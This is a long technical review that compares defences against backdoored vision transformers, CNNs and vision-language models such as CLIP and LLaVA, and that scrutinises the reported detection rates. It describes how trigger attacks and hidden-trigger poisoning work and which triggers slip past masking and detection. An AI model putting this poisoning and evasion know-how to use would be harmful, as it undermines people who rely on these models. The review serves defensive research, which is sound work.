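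The false positive rates show that these tests didn't follow the published rule closely. The rule's two percentile thresholds can flag at most 20% of the calibration images, yet 11 of the 13 false positive rates exceed 20%. Neither paper states the thresholds or the number of trials for this baseline. Unrepresentative calibration images or different thresholds could produce the excess, as with the original TinyImageNet results.

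For BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, the BackdoorIDS paper reports a TPR of 82.97% and the DetectViT paper reports 86.97%, but both report an FPR of 26.78%. Two fresh runs with random patches would be unlikely to give the same FPR to two decimal places on 47,500 clean images. Both papers used 2,500 triggered images, so the TPR from a single run must be a multiple of 0.04 percentage points. Neither reported TPR is, though an average over several runs could give either figure. The likeliest explanation, though still a guess, is that the six authors reused their earlier result and miscopied one digit. The two papers also give identical BadCLIP and BadVision figures for DeDe, a detector that trains a decoder to reconstruct images. It is safer to count the two BadCLIP results as one measurement.

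The papers disagree about whether the detector can be applied to captioning. BackdoorIDS reports a TPR of 41.00% and an FPR of 27.54% for the detector on the BadVision attack, where LLaVA-1.5 writes a sentence about each image. DetectViT calls label-based methods entirely inapplicable to that attack because the model's output is free text. A caption's wording can change without its meaning changing, so counting changes requires a rule for what counts as one. BackdoorIDS doesn't explain the rule it used, which makes the 41% hard to interpret. That rate also comes from only 100 triggered images, so sampling error alone is about ten points either way.

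The same two papers offer mixed support for the claim that the detector works better on ViTs than on CNNs. On BadCLIP, it caught 83% of triggered images with a ViT encoder and 63% with a ResNet-50, and its FPR was lower with the ViT. On BadEncoder and DRUPE, the TPRs for ResNets and a small ViT differ by little more than one percentage point. The BadEncoder comparison also changes the dataset, so only the DRUPE comparison, which uses GTSRB for both architectures, comes close to isolating the effect of architecture.

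### What could explain the spread

The BadViT attack is the most useful case because three groups tested the detector against it with a trigger that fills exactly one patch, so trigger size can't explain why their results differ. The detector caught 90.61% of triggered images in the DetectViT tests and between 0% and 35.4% in the PASTA tests. In the BadViT paper, it could not separate triggered images from clean ones.

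Different thresholds could explain much of the disagreement between results. For a one-cell trigger, the calculated detection rate over 20 drops falls from 86% at a drop threshold of 0 to 0.2% at 6, the threshold that Shen and colleagues obtained on DeiT-Small. A low threshold also raises the false positive rate, which fits the DetectViT results. A high threshold fits the PASTA results.

DetectViT may have been run with 25 trials of each edit and a drop threshold of 0. Huang and colleagues measured 0.67 to 0.83 seconds per image for the patch-processing detector and 0.012 to 0.016 seconds for their own method, which needs little more than one forward pass. The ratio is between 51 and 54, and 25 trials of each edit, run one at a time, would take 51 passes. With these settings, the calculated chance of hitting a one-cell trigger at least once is about 91%, close to the reported 90.61%. Both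 matches may be coincidence, but anyone rerunning the test could start there.

Thresholds cannot explain the conflict over BadNets on CIFAR-10. A stricter threshold raises the TPR and the FPR together, whereas the original result is better on both measures than the PASTA result. The models or the edits must have differed as well. There are three candidates, all guesses:

- **Fine-tuning.** The BadNets model of Liu and colleagues labelled 94.84% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 98.93% for the model of Doan and colleagues. On the ImageNet subset the attack lowered clean accuracy from 96.80% to 89.00%. A less accurate model may change its label more easily on clean images, which raises the drop threshold. This can't be the whole story, since the WaNet model was as accurate as the clean one on CIFAR-10 and the detector still caught only 0.2% of its triggered images.
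- **Share of patches dropped.** Doan and colleagues recommend dropping about 10%. Removing a one-patch trigger that often should stop about 10% of attacks, but the drops in the PASTA robustness test stopped 42% of the BadNets attacks. Those drops may have been much larger. Larger drops would also change the labels of more clean images if the detector used them.
- **Position of the trigger on the grid.** BadCLIP's trigger is a square 32 pixels wide in the centre of a 224-pixel image. It coincides with one patch of ViT-B/32, but on an 8 by 8 grid it straddles four cells, so 33% of drops would damage it. A 16-pixel square in a corner lies within one cell, and only 9.4% of drops would hit it.

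The last candidate can explain only part of the difference between attacks. BadEncoder and DRUPE use the same white square, 10 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image, which touches nine cells of an 8 by 8 grid, so about 61% of drops would damage it. Yet in both papers, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower for DRUPE than for BadEncoder. DRUPE trains the encoder to make triggered images resemble clean ones internally, so how the attacker trains the backdoor matters too.

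The dataset has no consistent effect on the detector's TPR. In the PASTA tests, the TPR on TrojViT was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 49.41% on CIFAR-100, while on BadViT it was 35.4% on the ImageNet subset and 0% on full ImageNet. The tests used one fine-tuned model per combination, so differences between training runs could produce such jumps. Repeating the test on several models trained with different random seeds would show how large those differences are.

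Public code could settle some of these questions, but only if it includes the baseline, with its thresholds, trial count and drop rate. Both papers by Huang and colleagues link to code for their own methods, and Liu and colleagues promise to release theirs on publication.

### What an alarm is worth

Even the better results produce mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on the fraction $p$ of incoming images that carry a trigger:

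$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Both papers by Huang and colleagues placed triggers in 5% of the test images. For BadCLIP in the DetectViT paper, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8697}{0.05 \times 0.8697 + 0.95 \times 0.2678} = \frac{0.0435}{0.2979} \approx 0.146.$$

On that test set of 50,000 images, the detector finds 2,174 triggered images and raises roughly 12,720 false alarms, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. For more than half to be correct at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall below 4.6%.

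If 5% of images carry a trigger, precision (the share of flagged images that carry one) is 24% for Low-Frequency and 7% for captioning. Low-Frequency is the best result in either paper apart from its high false positive rate. With the average PASTA rates for earlier attacks, precision is 3.7%, lower than the 5% a defender would get by flagging images at random. If only one image in 1,000 carries a trigger, about one alarm in 310 is correct with the BadCLIP figures.

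Huang and colleagues measured the effect of these alarms when a defender rejects every flagged image. They count a rejected clean image as an error and a rejected triggered image as a failed attack. Each pair in the table gives the figure without the detector, then with it.

| Attack and model | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Detection time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 99.48 → 15.11 | 79.11 → 59.26 | 0.082 |
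| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 83.05 → 14.87 | 74.99 → 40.26 | 0.084 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.61 → 38.22 | 57.48 → 38.97 | 0.932 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 99.99 → 16.44 | 61.39 → 45.69 | 0.883 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 99.00 → 58.00 | 85.30 → 62.11 (caption score) | 15.113 |

On the ViT, the detector stops five out of six attacks, but the user loses about a quarter of the correct answers. The DRUPE row can't be right as printed, because rejecting 25.13% of clean images can lower accuracy by at most 25.13 points, and the table shows a loss of nearly 35.

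The detector took 15.1 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, longer than the 9.9 seconds the model needs to write a caption. Running 20 trials of each edit requires 41 captions, which would take far longer than 15.1 seconds to write one after another. Huang and colleagues must have processed the copies of the image in parallel, used fewer trials or compared something other than full captions.

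## Does masking chosen regions work better than dropping patches at random?

Small random drops usually miss a small trigger, and larger ones change the predicted labels of more clean images. A defender who knew where the trigger was could cover only that region. Some defences use the model's attention to guess the location. Others try every location in turn, or use a second model to repaint the regions they cover. All of them try to return the correct label instead of flagging the input, so the relevant measures are clean accuracy and the remaining ASR.

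### Covering the region with the most attention

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, locate the trigger by finding the part of the image that contributed most to the predicted label. For a ViT they use GradRollout, which multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of that label's score (how much the score would change if the weight changed), averages over the attention heads and combines the layers into a heatmap. The defender then puts a black square over the hottest point, classifies the image again and uses the second label as the final answer.

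They tested this against an attack that never shows its trigger in the training data. The attacker starts from a correctly labelled picture $t$ of the target class and looks for a picture $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon,$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is a picture from some other class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on it, and $f$ gives the model's internal features. No pixel of $z$ differs from $t$ by more than $\epsilon$, so $z$ looks like an ordinary picture of the target class, but the model represents it much like a triggered one. Subramanya and colleagues added 600 such pictures to ImageNet, 0.05% of the training set, and trained only the last layer of each model. The trigger was a square 30 pixels wide, and so was the block. The table gives averages over ten pairs of source and target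 classes, in per cent. Overlap is the area that block and trigger share divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (CNN) | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 (CNN) | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 0.04 |
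| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 0.27 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 83.9 | 31.0 | 85.3 | 74.2 | 0.66 |

If the block and the trigger are squares of equal size, an overlap of 0.47 means the block covers about 64% of the trigger, and 0.04 means about 8%. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the published version of the work, repeats the overlap figures. The ViT's heatmap peaked sharply on the trigger, while the hottest region in the CNNs' heatmaps did not include it. Two other heatmap methods did no better on ResNet18.

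Blocking also raised the share of attacked pictures that ViT-Base assigned to their original class from 21.4% to 66%. Its accuracy on pictures from the same classes without a trigger was 77.4%.

Blocking also suits ViTs because a black square reduces their accuracy less. The square used here covers under 2% of the image, yet it lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 13 points for the three CNNs and by only 2 for ViT-Base. CaiT lost 11 points, though, so transformers do not always tolerate the block well. Subramanya and colleagues count PatchConv as a transformer, but it is a convolutional network with an attention layer added. If blocking works there too, it may depend on a readable attention map near the output rather than on the transformer design as a whole.

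The claim that heatmaps can't find triggers in CNNs is probably too strong. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) reran Februus, an older defence that uses a CNN's heatmap to find the trigger, cuts out that region and fills it with a generative model. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with small visible triggers, Februus lowered the ASR from 99.9% to 6.1%. They picked the best threshold for each case, which makes the method look better than it would in practice, but it could not have lowered the ASR this much if the heatmap had missed the trigger. Heatmaps may have failed on the CNNs of Subramanya and colleagues because those had weaker backdoors, learned by the last layer alone from pictures without a visible trigger.

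An architecture that is easy to clean may also be easy to poison. *Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?* ranks the ViT as the least robust to backdoors of the architectures it compares, and ResMLP, which has no attention, as the most robust.

The defender has to guess the trigger's size. Subramanya and colleagues varied the block from 10 to 70 pixels and found the lowest ASR at 30, the trigger's actual size, but almost every size was better than no defence. They also tried blocking the most attended region during training, which lowered the ASR for ViT-Base further, to 12.6%, and recovered part of the lost accuracy. A defender who downloads a finished checkpoint would have to retrain it to get these improvements.

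### One block against six attacks

Liu and colleagues reran attention-guided blocking on ViT-Base for the PASTA paper. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent without and then with blocking. "Hidden trigger" is the attack they list as BAVT, presumably the one Subramanya and colleagues used.

| Attack | ImageNet subset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8 → 11.8 | 99.9 → 3.0 | 99.7 → 33.6 | 97.8 → 1.6 |
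| BadViT | 100.0 → 52.0 | 99.9 → 98.4 | 100.0 → 99.3 | 99.9 → 99.1 |
| TrojViT | 99.6 → 94.8 | 99.7 → 99.4 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 100.0 → 98.2 |
| DBIA | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Hidden trigger | 77.4 → 50.0 | 81.3 → 72.2 | 69.6 → 56.0 | 83.2 → 81.6 |
| WaNet | 92.4 → 78.4 | 96.7 → 88.8 | 99.8 → 14.5 | 99.3 → 1.6 |

The block works well against the single BadNets patch but does nothing against DBIA's 48-pixel square. Liu and colleagues don't give the size of their block. If it was one patch, it hid a ninth of that square, and even a 30-pixel block would hide at most 39%. The rest of the square is evidently enough to activate the backdoor, as it was under random dropping. TrojViT's trigger has several patches, so it leaves more than one peak to cover. It also changes the pictures more than DBIA's does, measured by the $l_2$ norm.

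The BadViT result is harder to explain, because a block on the hottest point should hide the trigger's single, attention-drawing patch. The block may have landed slightly off and left a strip of the trigger visible. The trigger strengths fit this explanation, since a strip of a stronger trigger is more likely to be enough to activate the backdoor. The BadViT patch changed the image by an $l_2$ norm of 42 on the ImageNet subset, where blocking halved the ASR, and by 69 to 209 on the other three datasets.

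Trigger strength may also explain the odd result for WaNet, whose warp leaves no region to cover. Blocking barely helped on the two ImageNet sets, where the warp has a norm above 30, but it nearly stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the norm is 5.5 and 1.9. A black square may disturb the model enough to hide such a faint trigger. It also reduced accuracy on clean images, by 20 and 17 points.

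Subramanya and colleagues cut the hidden trigger's attack success rate on ImageNet from 61.4% to 16.4%, but the rerun by Liu and colleagues cut it only from 81.3% to 72.2%. A block smaller than the trigger would explain the smaller drop, since one 16-pixel patch hides at most 28% of a 30-pixel square. Liu and colleagues also poisoned and fine-tuned their own models.

The same paper's results on the ImageNet subset can be compared directly with those for random dropping. The results are averages over the six attacks in the table above.

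| Edit | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Random patch drop | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| One block on the most attended region | 87.5 | 64.5 |

Masking one block stops about as many attacks on average as random dropping does, and it lowers clean accuracy by 5 points instead of 20. But masking is far better on BadNets (11.8% against 58.2%) and worse on TrojViT (94.8% against 74.0%). These figures compare single edits. A detector that counts label changes over many random drops can use a small average difference that relabelling after one edit can't.

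### Sliding a mask over every position

A defender who does not trust the attention map can mask each region in turn. This method comes from work on adversarial patches, which are stickers that an attacker designs at test time to fool an untampered model. *PatchCleanser* (2021) applies it to any classifier and can prove that some images are safe from such attacks.

The defender needs a set of masks such that any sticker up to a given size lies wholly under at least one of them. Suppose the sticker is at most $p$ pixels wide and the masks start every $s$ pixels. The nearest mask may start up to $s-1$ pixels before the sticker, so each mask must be at least

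$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide, a bound that *PatchCURE* (2023) restates. For a sticker of 32 pixels on a 224-pixel image, masks 64 pixels wide at steps of 33 pixels give six positions in each direction, or 36 masks. Nine masks would do as well, but each would have to be 96 pixels wide and would hide 18% of the picture instead of 8%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, describes sticker size and number of masks as the two security parameters.

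The defender classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, the defender outputs that answer. Otherwise, for each mask whose answer differs from the majority, the defender classifies the image again with that mask and each of the other masks in turn. If all of these two-mask answers match that mask's original answer, the defender outputs it. If no mask passes this test, the defender outputs the majority answer.

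Suppose the model gives a clean image $x$ its true label $y$ under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. An attacker adds a sticker to $x$, producing $x'$. Some mask $m^*$ covers the sticker entirely, so $x$ and $x'$ are identical under $m^*$, and the model answers $y$ for both.

- If all the one-mask answers agree, they agree on $y$.
- If $y$ is in the minority, $m^*$ is a dissenter. Adding any second mask still leaves the sticker covered, so every two-mask answer is $y$, and the defender accepts $y$.
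- A dissenter with some wrong label can never pass, because one of its second-round tests adds $m^*$, and there the answer is $y$. So if $y$ is the majority answer, it stands.

The output is $y$ in every case, whatever the sticker looks like and wherever it is.

The argument holds however the sticker came to control the model's output, so it also applies to a trigger in a backdoored model. An attacker who controls training can sabotage the condition, for instance by training the model to output "truck" whenever an image contains a black square, but the defender would discover this by testing clean images under masks. Checking the condition requires the clean version of an image, so the defender can't tell whether the guarantee covers an image that has just arrived. Instead, the defender uses labelled clean images to estimate the share that the guarantee covers, called the certified robust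 accuracy. With 36 masks, this takes 666 model runs per image.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that are weak for backdoors. The defender must know the maximum size of the trigger, and 64-pixel masks chosen for a 32-pixel trigger guarantee nothing against DBIA's 48-pixel trigger. The trigger must fit under one mask, so the guarantee doesn't cover reflections, warps or patches scattered over the image. The model must also classify the image correctly with two regions masked. PatchCleanser fine-tunes the classifier on images with masked squares to achieve this, according to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). A ViT should need less of this fine-tuning because it loses little accuracy when patches are missing.

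The column-voting scheme of Salman and colleagues transfers to backdoors in the same way, because the model labels every column that doesn't contain the trigger exactly as it would in the clean image. The scheme requires a clear majority of correct votes rather than unanimity, but the model must be trained on columns.

Sun and colleagues tested double masking on backdoored models, all of them CNNs. The triggers were white or coloured squares up to 3 pixels wide on small pictures, and icons 15 pixels wide on larger ones. On CIFAR-10 the ASR fell only from 99.0% to 55.0%, and the models gave the right label to 43.9% of the triggered pictures. The third assumption failed because covering the trigger often produced a stray label, neither the true class nor the target. One stray label in the second round is enough to reject the correct dissenting label, and the defence then returns the majority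 label, which is the target class.

They also tried a relaxed version that takes a vote instead of requiring unanimity. It recovered 86.1% of the triggered pictures, but clean accuracy dropped from 93.3% to 57.6%, probably because a single unlucky mask could now overturn the right answer on a clean picture. Their defender has only black-box access to the model, so they could not fine-tune it on masked pictures. These results are therefore weak evidence about how the method would perform on a ViT, or on any model trained to handle masks.

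### Masking, then filling the hole

Sun and colleagues propose filling in the covered region instead of leaving it black. They use a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct missing patches, which it can do even when 75% of an image's patches are gone. The autoencoder has no information about the trigger, so it is unlikely to reproduce it. Their method needs no clean data and only the suspect model's predicted labels, and it works in three stages.

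It begins by looking for the trigger. The defender hides a random 75% of the 196 patches, lets the autoencoder fill them in, and classifies the result, 25 times in all. Each patch gets two scores. One is high where the restored picture looks unlike the original. The other records how often hiding the patch went together with a changed label:

$$S^{(l)} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25} m_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{F(x) \neq F(\tilde{x}_i)\}$$

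Here $m_i$ is 1 for hidden patches and 0 for the rest, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the restored picture, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. This method is close to the drop test of Doan and colleagues, but it uses the label changes to locate the trigger, while the drop test only counts them.

The first scores do not separate the trigger's patch well from the others. If a trigger fills one patch and the label changes exactly when that patch is hidden, the trigger's patch scores 0.75 on average, but any other patch scores about 0.56 because it is often hidden at the same time as the trigger's patch.

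The second stage widens this gap. It picks half of the most suspicious patches, preferring neighbours of those already picked because a trigger usually covers connected patches, then hides and repaints them. If the label changes, the scores of the hidden patches go up by 0.05 and those of the other half go down by 0.05. If it doesn't, the reverse happens. Ten rounds can move a score by up to 0.5.

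Finally, the defender averages the two scores and makes five copies of the image, each with the areas scoring above a different threshold repainted. The defender then merges the copies and classifies the merged image. If the thresholds would repaint more than a quarter of the image, the defender raises them.

The table compares the methods on the same backdoored CNNs. Each cell gives accuracy, in per cent, on clean pictures and then on triggered ones. The last row uses the larger of two autoencoders.

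| Defence | CIFAR-10 | 10 ImageNet classes | 50 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 / 0.9 | 89.5 / 9.7 | 84.0 / 0.5 | 82.3 / 0.2 |
| Double masking | 89.9 / 43.9 | 84.5 / 58.0 | 79.6 / 45.7 | 78.9 / 43.4 |
| Double masking, relaxed | 57.6 / 86.1 | 62.0 / 80.8 | 54.1 / 79.3 | 52.1 / 78.0 |
| Mask and restore | 92.7 / 91.1 | 83.9 / 83.7 | 72.6 / 76.1 | 69.5 / 73.9 |

Mask-and-restore does very well on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy on clean images falls as the number of classes grows, and with 100 classes it is well below that of double masking. Sun and colleagues note that restorations of large images differ more from the originals in fine detail, which raises the scores of harmless patches. Repainting those patches may erase what distinguishes similar classes.

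The method can handle some triggers that no single mask covers. Against coloured curves that vary between images and are often in several fragments, the smaller autoencoder lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 10.5%. On traffic signs, 21.4% of these attacks still succeeded. Against a faint square of noise on the ten ImageNet classes, slightly shrinking the image and padding it at random worked better, with an ASR of 4.8% compared with 14.3% for the method. The method does not address triggers that cover the whole image, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

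### What each defence costs

The run counts for double masking and mask-and-restore follow from the settings described above. The last column gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The losses come from different models and datasets, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Defence | Runs of the suspect model per image | Other work | Needs | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
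| Random drops and shuffles, 20 of each | 41 | none | labels | flags clean images instead |
| Attention-guided blocking | 2 | one backward pass for the heatmap | attention weights and gradients | 2.1 (ViT-Base, original); 5.1 to 14.8 (averages per dataset, rerun) |
| Double masking, 36 masks | 36 if all agree, otherwise 72 or more | none | labels | 2.5 to 5.0 (CNNs) |
| Mask and restore | 47 | 50 runs of the autoencoder | labels | 0.1 to 12.8 (CNNs) |

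Attention-guided blocking needs by far the least computation, even though the factor of two that Subramanya and colleagues report doesn't include the backward pass. But it can't be used through an interface that returns only labels.

These defences relabel every image, so the accuracy loss in the last column applies to all clean images. If 100 of 100,000 images carry a BadNets trigger, blocking on the ImageNet subset prevents 88 attacks and adds about 1,000 wrong labels on clean images. On CIFAR-100 it prevents 96 attacks and adds over 19,000 wrong labels. Relabelling only the images that a detector has flagged would reduce these errors to a number roughly proportional to the detector's false positive rate, but it would miss every triggered image the detector does not flag.

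## Is it better to watch embeddings or attention than label changes?

A label shows only which class has the highest probability. If dropping patches lowers the probability of "truck" from 99% to 55%, the label stays the same, but with only two classes, a drop from 51% to 49% changes it. If the model outputs captions instead of labels, a defender has no label changes to count.

Tracking the embedding or the attention weights avoids these problems. The embedding moves by a measurable distance with every edit, however the model later uses it. The attention weights show how the model combined the patches to produce the embedding. BackdoorIDS tracks the embedding, and DetectViT, by the same six researchers, uses the attention weights.

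### How BackdoorIDS works

Huang and colleagues observe that a working trigger dominates the embedding, so covering parts of the cat in a triggered picture changes the embedding very little. Once enough of the picture is covered, the trigger fails, the model responds to what is left of the cat, and the embedding jumps. The embedding of a clean picture changes steadily instead, because each covered patch removes a little of the evidence. BackdoorIDS tests for the jump.

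1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and cover the cells one at a time in random order, keeping the earlier ones covered.
2. Compute an embedding for each image in the first three quarters of this sequence, about 192 images. The rest is unusable because even clean embeddings shift abruptly when almost nothing is left.
3. Measure how far apart the first $k = 5$ embeddings are, using the cosine distance $d_{ij}$, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way.
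4. Multiply their average distance by a scaling factor $s$ to get a radius:

$$r = s \cdot \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}$$

5. Cluster the whole sequence with this radius and flag the image if the result has more than one cluster.

The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, links points that lie within the radius of each other in dense regions. A long chain of small steps therefore stays one cluster, even if its two ends are far apart. Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.004 apart on average and $s$ is 50. The radius is 0.2, and a drift in steps of 0.01 never breaks the chain. If the first five embeddings of a triggered image are only 0.0004 apart, the radius is 0.02, and a jump of 0.4 splits the sequence in two. (These distances are invented.)

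The method needs no clean images because it sets the radius for each image from that image alone. But if the first few cells removed are all clear sky, a clean image gets a tiny radius, and covering the bird later looks like a jump. DBSCAN also labels isolated points as noise, and the published rule counts distinct cluster labels, so one stray embedding may be enough to flag an image.

### What BackdoorIDS catches and what it costs

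Huang and colleagues tested the detector on five backdoored encoders. The figure before each arrow is without the detector, and the figure after it is with the detector when the defender rejects every flagged image.

| Attack and encoder | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.78 | 17.38 | 99.48 → 4.53 | 79.11 → 65.69 | 0.031 |
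| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.75 | 19.18 | 83.05 → 7.59 | 74.99 → 55.95 | 0.032 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.08 | 28.38 | 99.61 → 6.92 | 57.48 → 42.49 | 0.219 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.84 | 25.76 | 99.99 → 4.12 | 61.39 → 46.92 | 0.201 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00 | 23.78 | 99.00 → 3.00 | 85.30 → 68.68 (caption score) | 3.225 |

The detector works on CNNs as well as ViTs, and on captions as well as labels. It stops nearly all the attacks, but it also rejects some clean images, which lowers clean accuracy by 13 to 19 points. The reported loss for DRUPE is probably too high. In a separate breakdown in the same paper, 9,860 of 11,998 clean images pass the detector and the model labels 78.03% of those correctly, which gives an overall clean accuracy of 64.1% instead of the reported 55.95%.

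The low TPR on DRUPE is also less worrying than it looks, because about half of the triggered images that the detector missed were harmless. The backdoor worked on only 48.98% of them, compared with 89.51% of the triggered images that the detector caught.

The 192 encoder runs take little time because a graphics processor handles them in parallel. On LLaVA-1.5, they add about a third to the captioning time.

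Most of the false alarms may be avoidable. Using a grid of 8 by 8 cells lowered the FPR on BadCLIP with ViT-B/32 from 25.76% to 6.67% and the TPR from 95.84% to 86.4%. If 5% of images carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 16% to 40%. The detector also needs only a quarter of the encoder runs. Larger cells change a clean image more in the first few steps, which gives a larger radius. A larger $k$ or $s$ also lowers the FPR sharply and the TPR only slightly.

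These settings are hard to choose without clean images. Huang and colleagues set $s$ to 5 for the small ResNets and to 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, after finding that large pretrained encoders move less in the first steps. A defender with an unfamiliar encoder has to guess which value applies and can't measure the resulting false positive rate. A few hundred clean images would solve this, but the method's main advantage over other detectors is that it doesn't need any.

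The random masking order matters little on average. Over ten random seeds, the TPR on BadCLIP stayed between 95.04% and 96.48%. Compression matters more, as detection failed completely when Huang and colleagues saved the BadCLIP test images as JPEGs with a quality setting below 40.

### How DetectViT works

DetectViT runs the encoder once on the unedited image and compares the attention weights of the heads in each layer. Huang and colleagues observed that the heads of a clean ViT look at different regions and are about equally focused. A conspicuous localized trigger makes nearly all heads attend to the same spot. A faint image-wide trigger makes some heads spread their attention over the whole image while others focus on a few patches.

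Let $a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weights that the classification token gives to the patches in layer $\ell$ and head $h$, rescaled to sum to 1. The first score measures overlap. It is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the $H$ heads, in the layer where that average is highest:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{\ell} \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}} \sum_{h < h'} \frac{a^{(\ell,h)} \cdot a^{(\ell,h')}}{\lVert a^{(\ell,h)} \rVert \, \lVert a^{(\ell,h')} \rVert}$$

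The second score measures how unevenly the heads concentrate. It uses the entropy of each head, which is low for a focused head and high for a diffuse one, and takes the variance across heads:

$$S_{\text{var}} = \max_{\ell} \operatorname{Var}_h\!\left( -\sum_{i=1}^{N} a^{(\ell,h)}_i \log a^{(\ell,h)}_i \right)$$

With 196 patches, a head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of $\log 196 \approx 5.28$, and a head that spreads it evenly over only four patches has an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If half of a layer's heads are of each kind, the variance of entropy across heads is about 3.8. If every head spreads its attention evenly over four patches, the variance is 0, whether or not the heads attend to the same four.

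High overlap alone does not indicate a trigger, since two heads that both spread their attention evenly also have a similarity of 1. On the models with localized triggers, the average overlap peaked between 0.84 and 0.93 for clean images and between 0.98 and 1.00 for triggered ones. The detector therefore depends on well-placed thresholds. For each score, the defender computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 64 to 128 clean images from any source, and flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold of $\mu + 3\sigma$.

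The two scores catch different triggers. On BadCLIP, the overlap score alone detected every triggered image. On BadVision, whose faint trigger covers the whole picture, the overlap score detected none and the unevenness score detected 96%. DRUPE is an exception to this pattern because its trigger is a white square, but the unevenness score accounts for almost all of the detection. The attack's stealth training suppresses the overlap.

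Most of DetectViT's running time goes to the encoder run that the model needs anyway. On LLaVA-1.5 it took 0.023 seconds per image, about 150 times as fast as BackdoorIDS. But it requires software that exposes the attention weights, which some fast implementations never store.

### The false positive rate depends on the calibration images

The best-known DetectViT result is a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 0.17% on BadCLIP, after calibration with 128 images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Huang and colleagues tested seven collections, including iNaturalist, with 64 and 128 images each, which makes 14 settings. The table gives the FPR in per cent for their default setting and the spread over all 14.

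| Attack | Default | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 1.58 | 1.58 | 3.8 | 10.37 |
| TrojViT | 5.94 | 3.66 | 9.4 | 20.33 |
| BadCLIP | 0.17 | 0.17 | 6.6 | 9.20 |
| BadVision | 3.00 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 9.15 |

The TPR barely depends on the calibration images. It stayed at 100% for BadViT and BadCLIP and never fell below 88% for the other two. The FPR depends on them heavily, and 0.17% is the lowest of the 14 results for BadCLIP. If one image in 1,000 carries a trigger, about 37% of alarms are correct at an FPR of 0.17%, and about 1.5% are correct at the median FPR.

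If the scores followed a normal distribution, each threshold would flag about 0.13% of clean images. Huang and colleagues found the distribution close to normal on three of the four models. On the fourth, TrojViT, 99.09% of clean test images still scored within three standard deviations of the mean for those images. Yet the overlap threshold calibrated on iNaturalist flagged 4.22% of them. The excess must come mainly from calibrating on one kind of image and testing on another. A defender who expects few triggered images could correct for this during deployment by raising the thresholds until the detector flags only a small share of incoming images.

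### Attacks that embeddings miss

The DetectViT paper compares both detectors on nine attacks. Each cell gives the TPR and then the FPR, in per cent.

| Attack | DetectViT (attention) | BackdoorIDS (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100.00 / 1.58 | 80.79 / 9.73 |
| TrojViT | 90.80 / 5.94 | 5.00 / 10.84 |
| BadCLIP | 100.00 / 0.17 | 93.24 / 16.88 |
| BadVision | 96.00 / 3.00 | 96.00 / 15.96 |
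| BadEncoder | 99.37 / 5.33 | 96.04 / 17.12 |
| DRUPE | 95.57 / 4.42 | 95.09 / 22.11 |
| Low-Frequency | 93.40 / 7.11 | 0.00 / 26.00 |
| Label-Consistent | 94.00 / 6.52 | 14.60 / 25.47 |
| Optimised blended trigger | 99.08 / 0.64 | 44.96 / 12.78 |

DetectViT matches or beats BackdoorIDS on every attack. The BackdoorIDS paper reports false positive rates on BadCLIP and BadVision that are 8 to 9 points higher than those here, and using them would widen DetectViT's margin. A larger scaling factor here could explain the difference, since increasing it lowers the false positive rate sharply and the true positive rate slightly.

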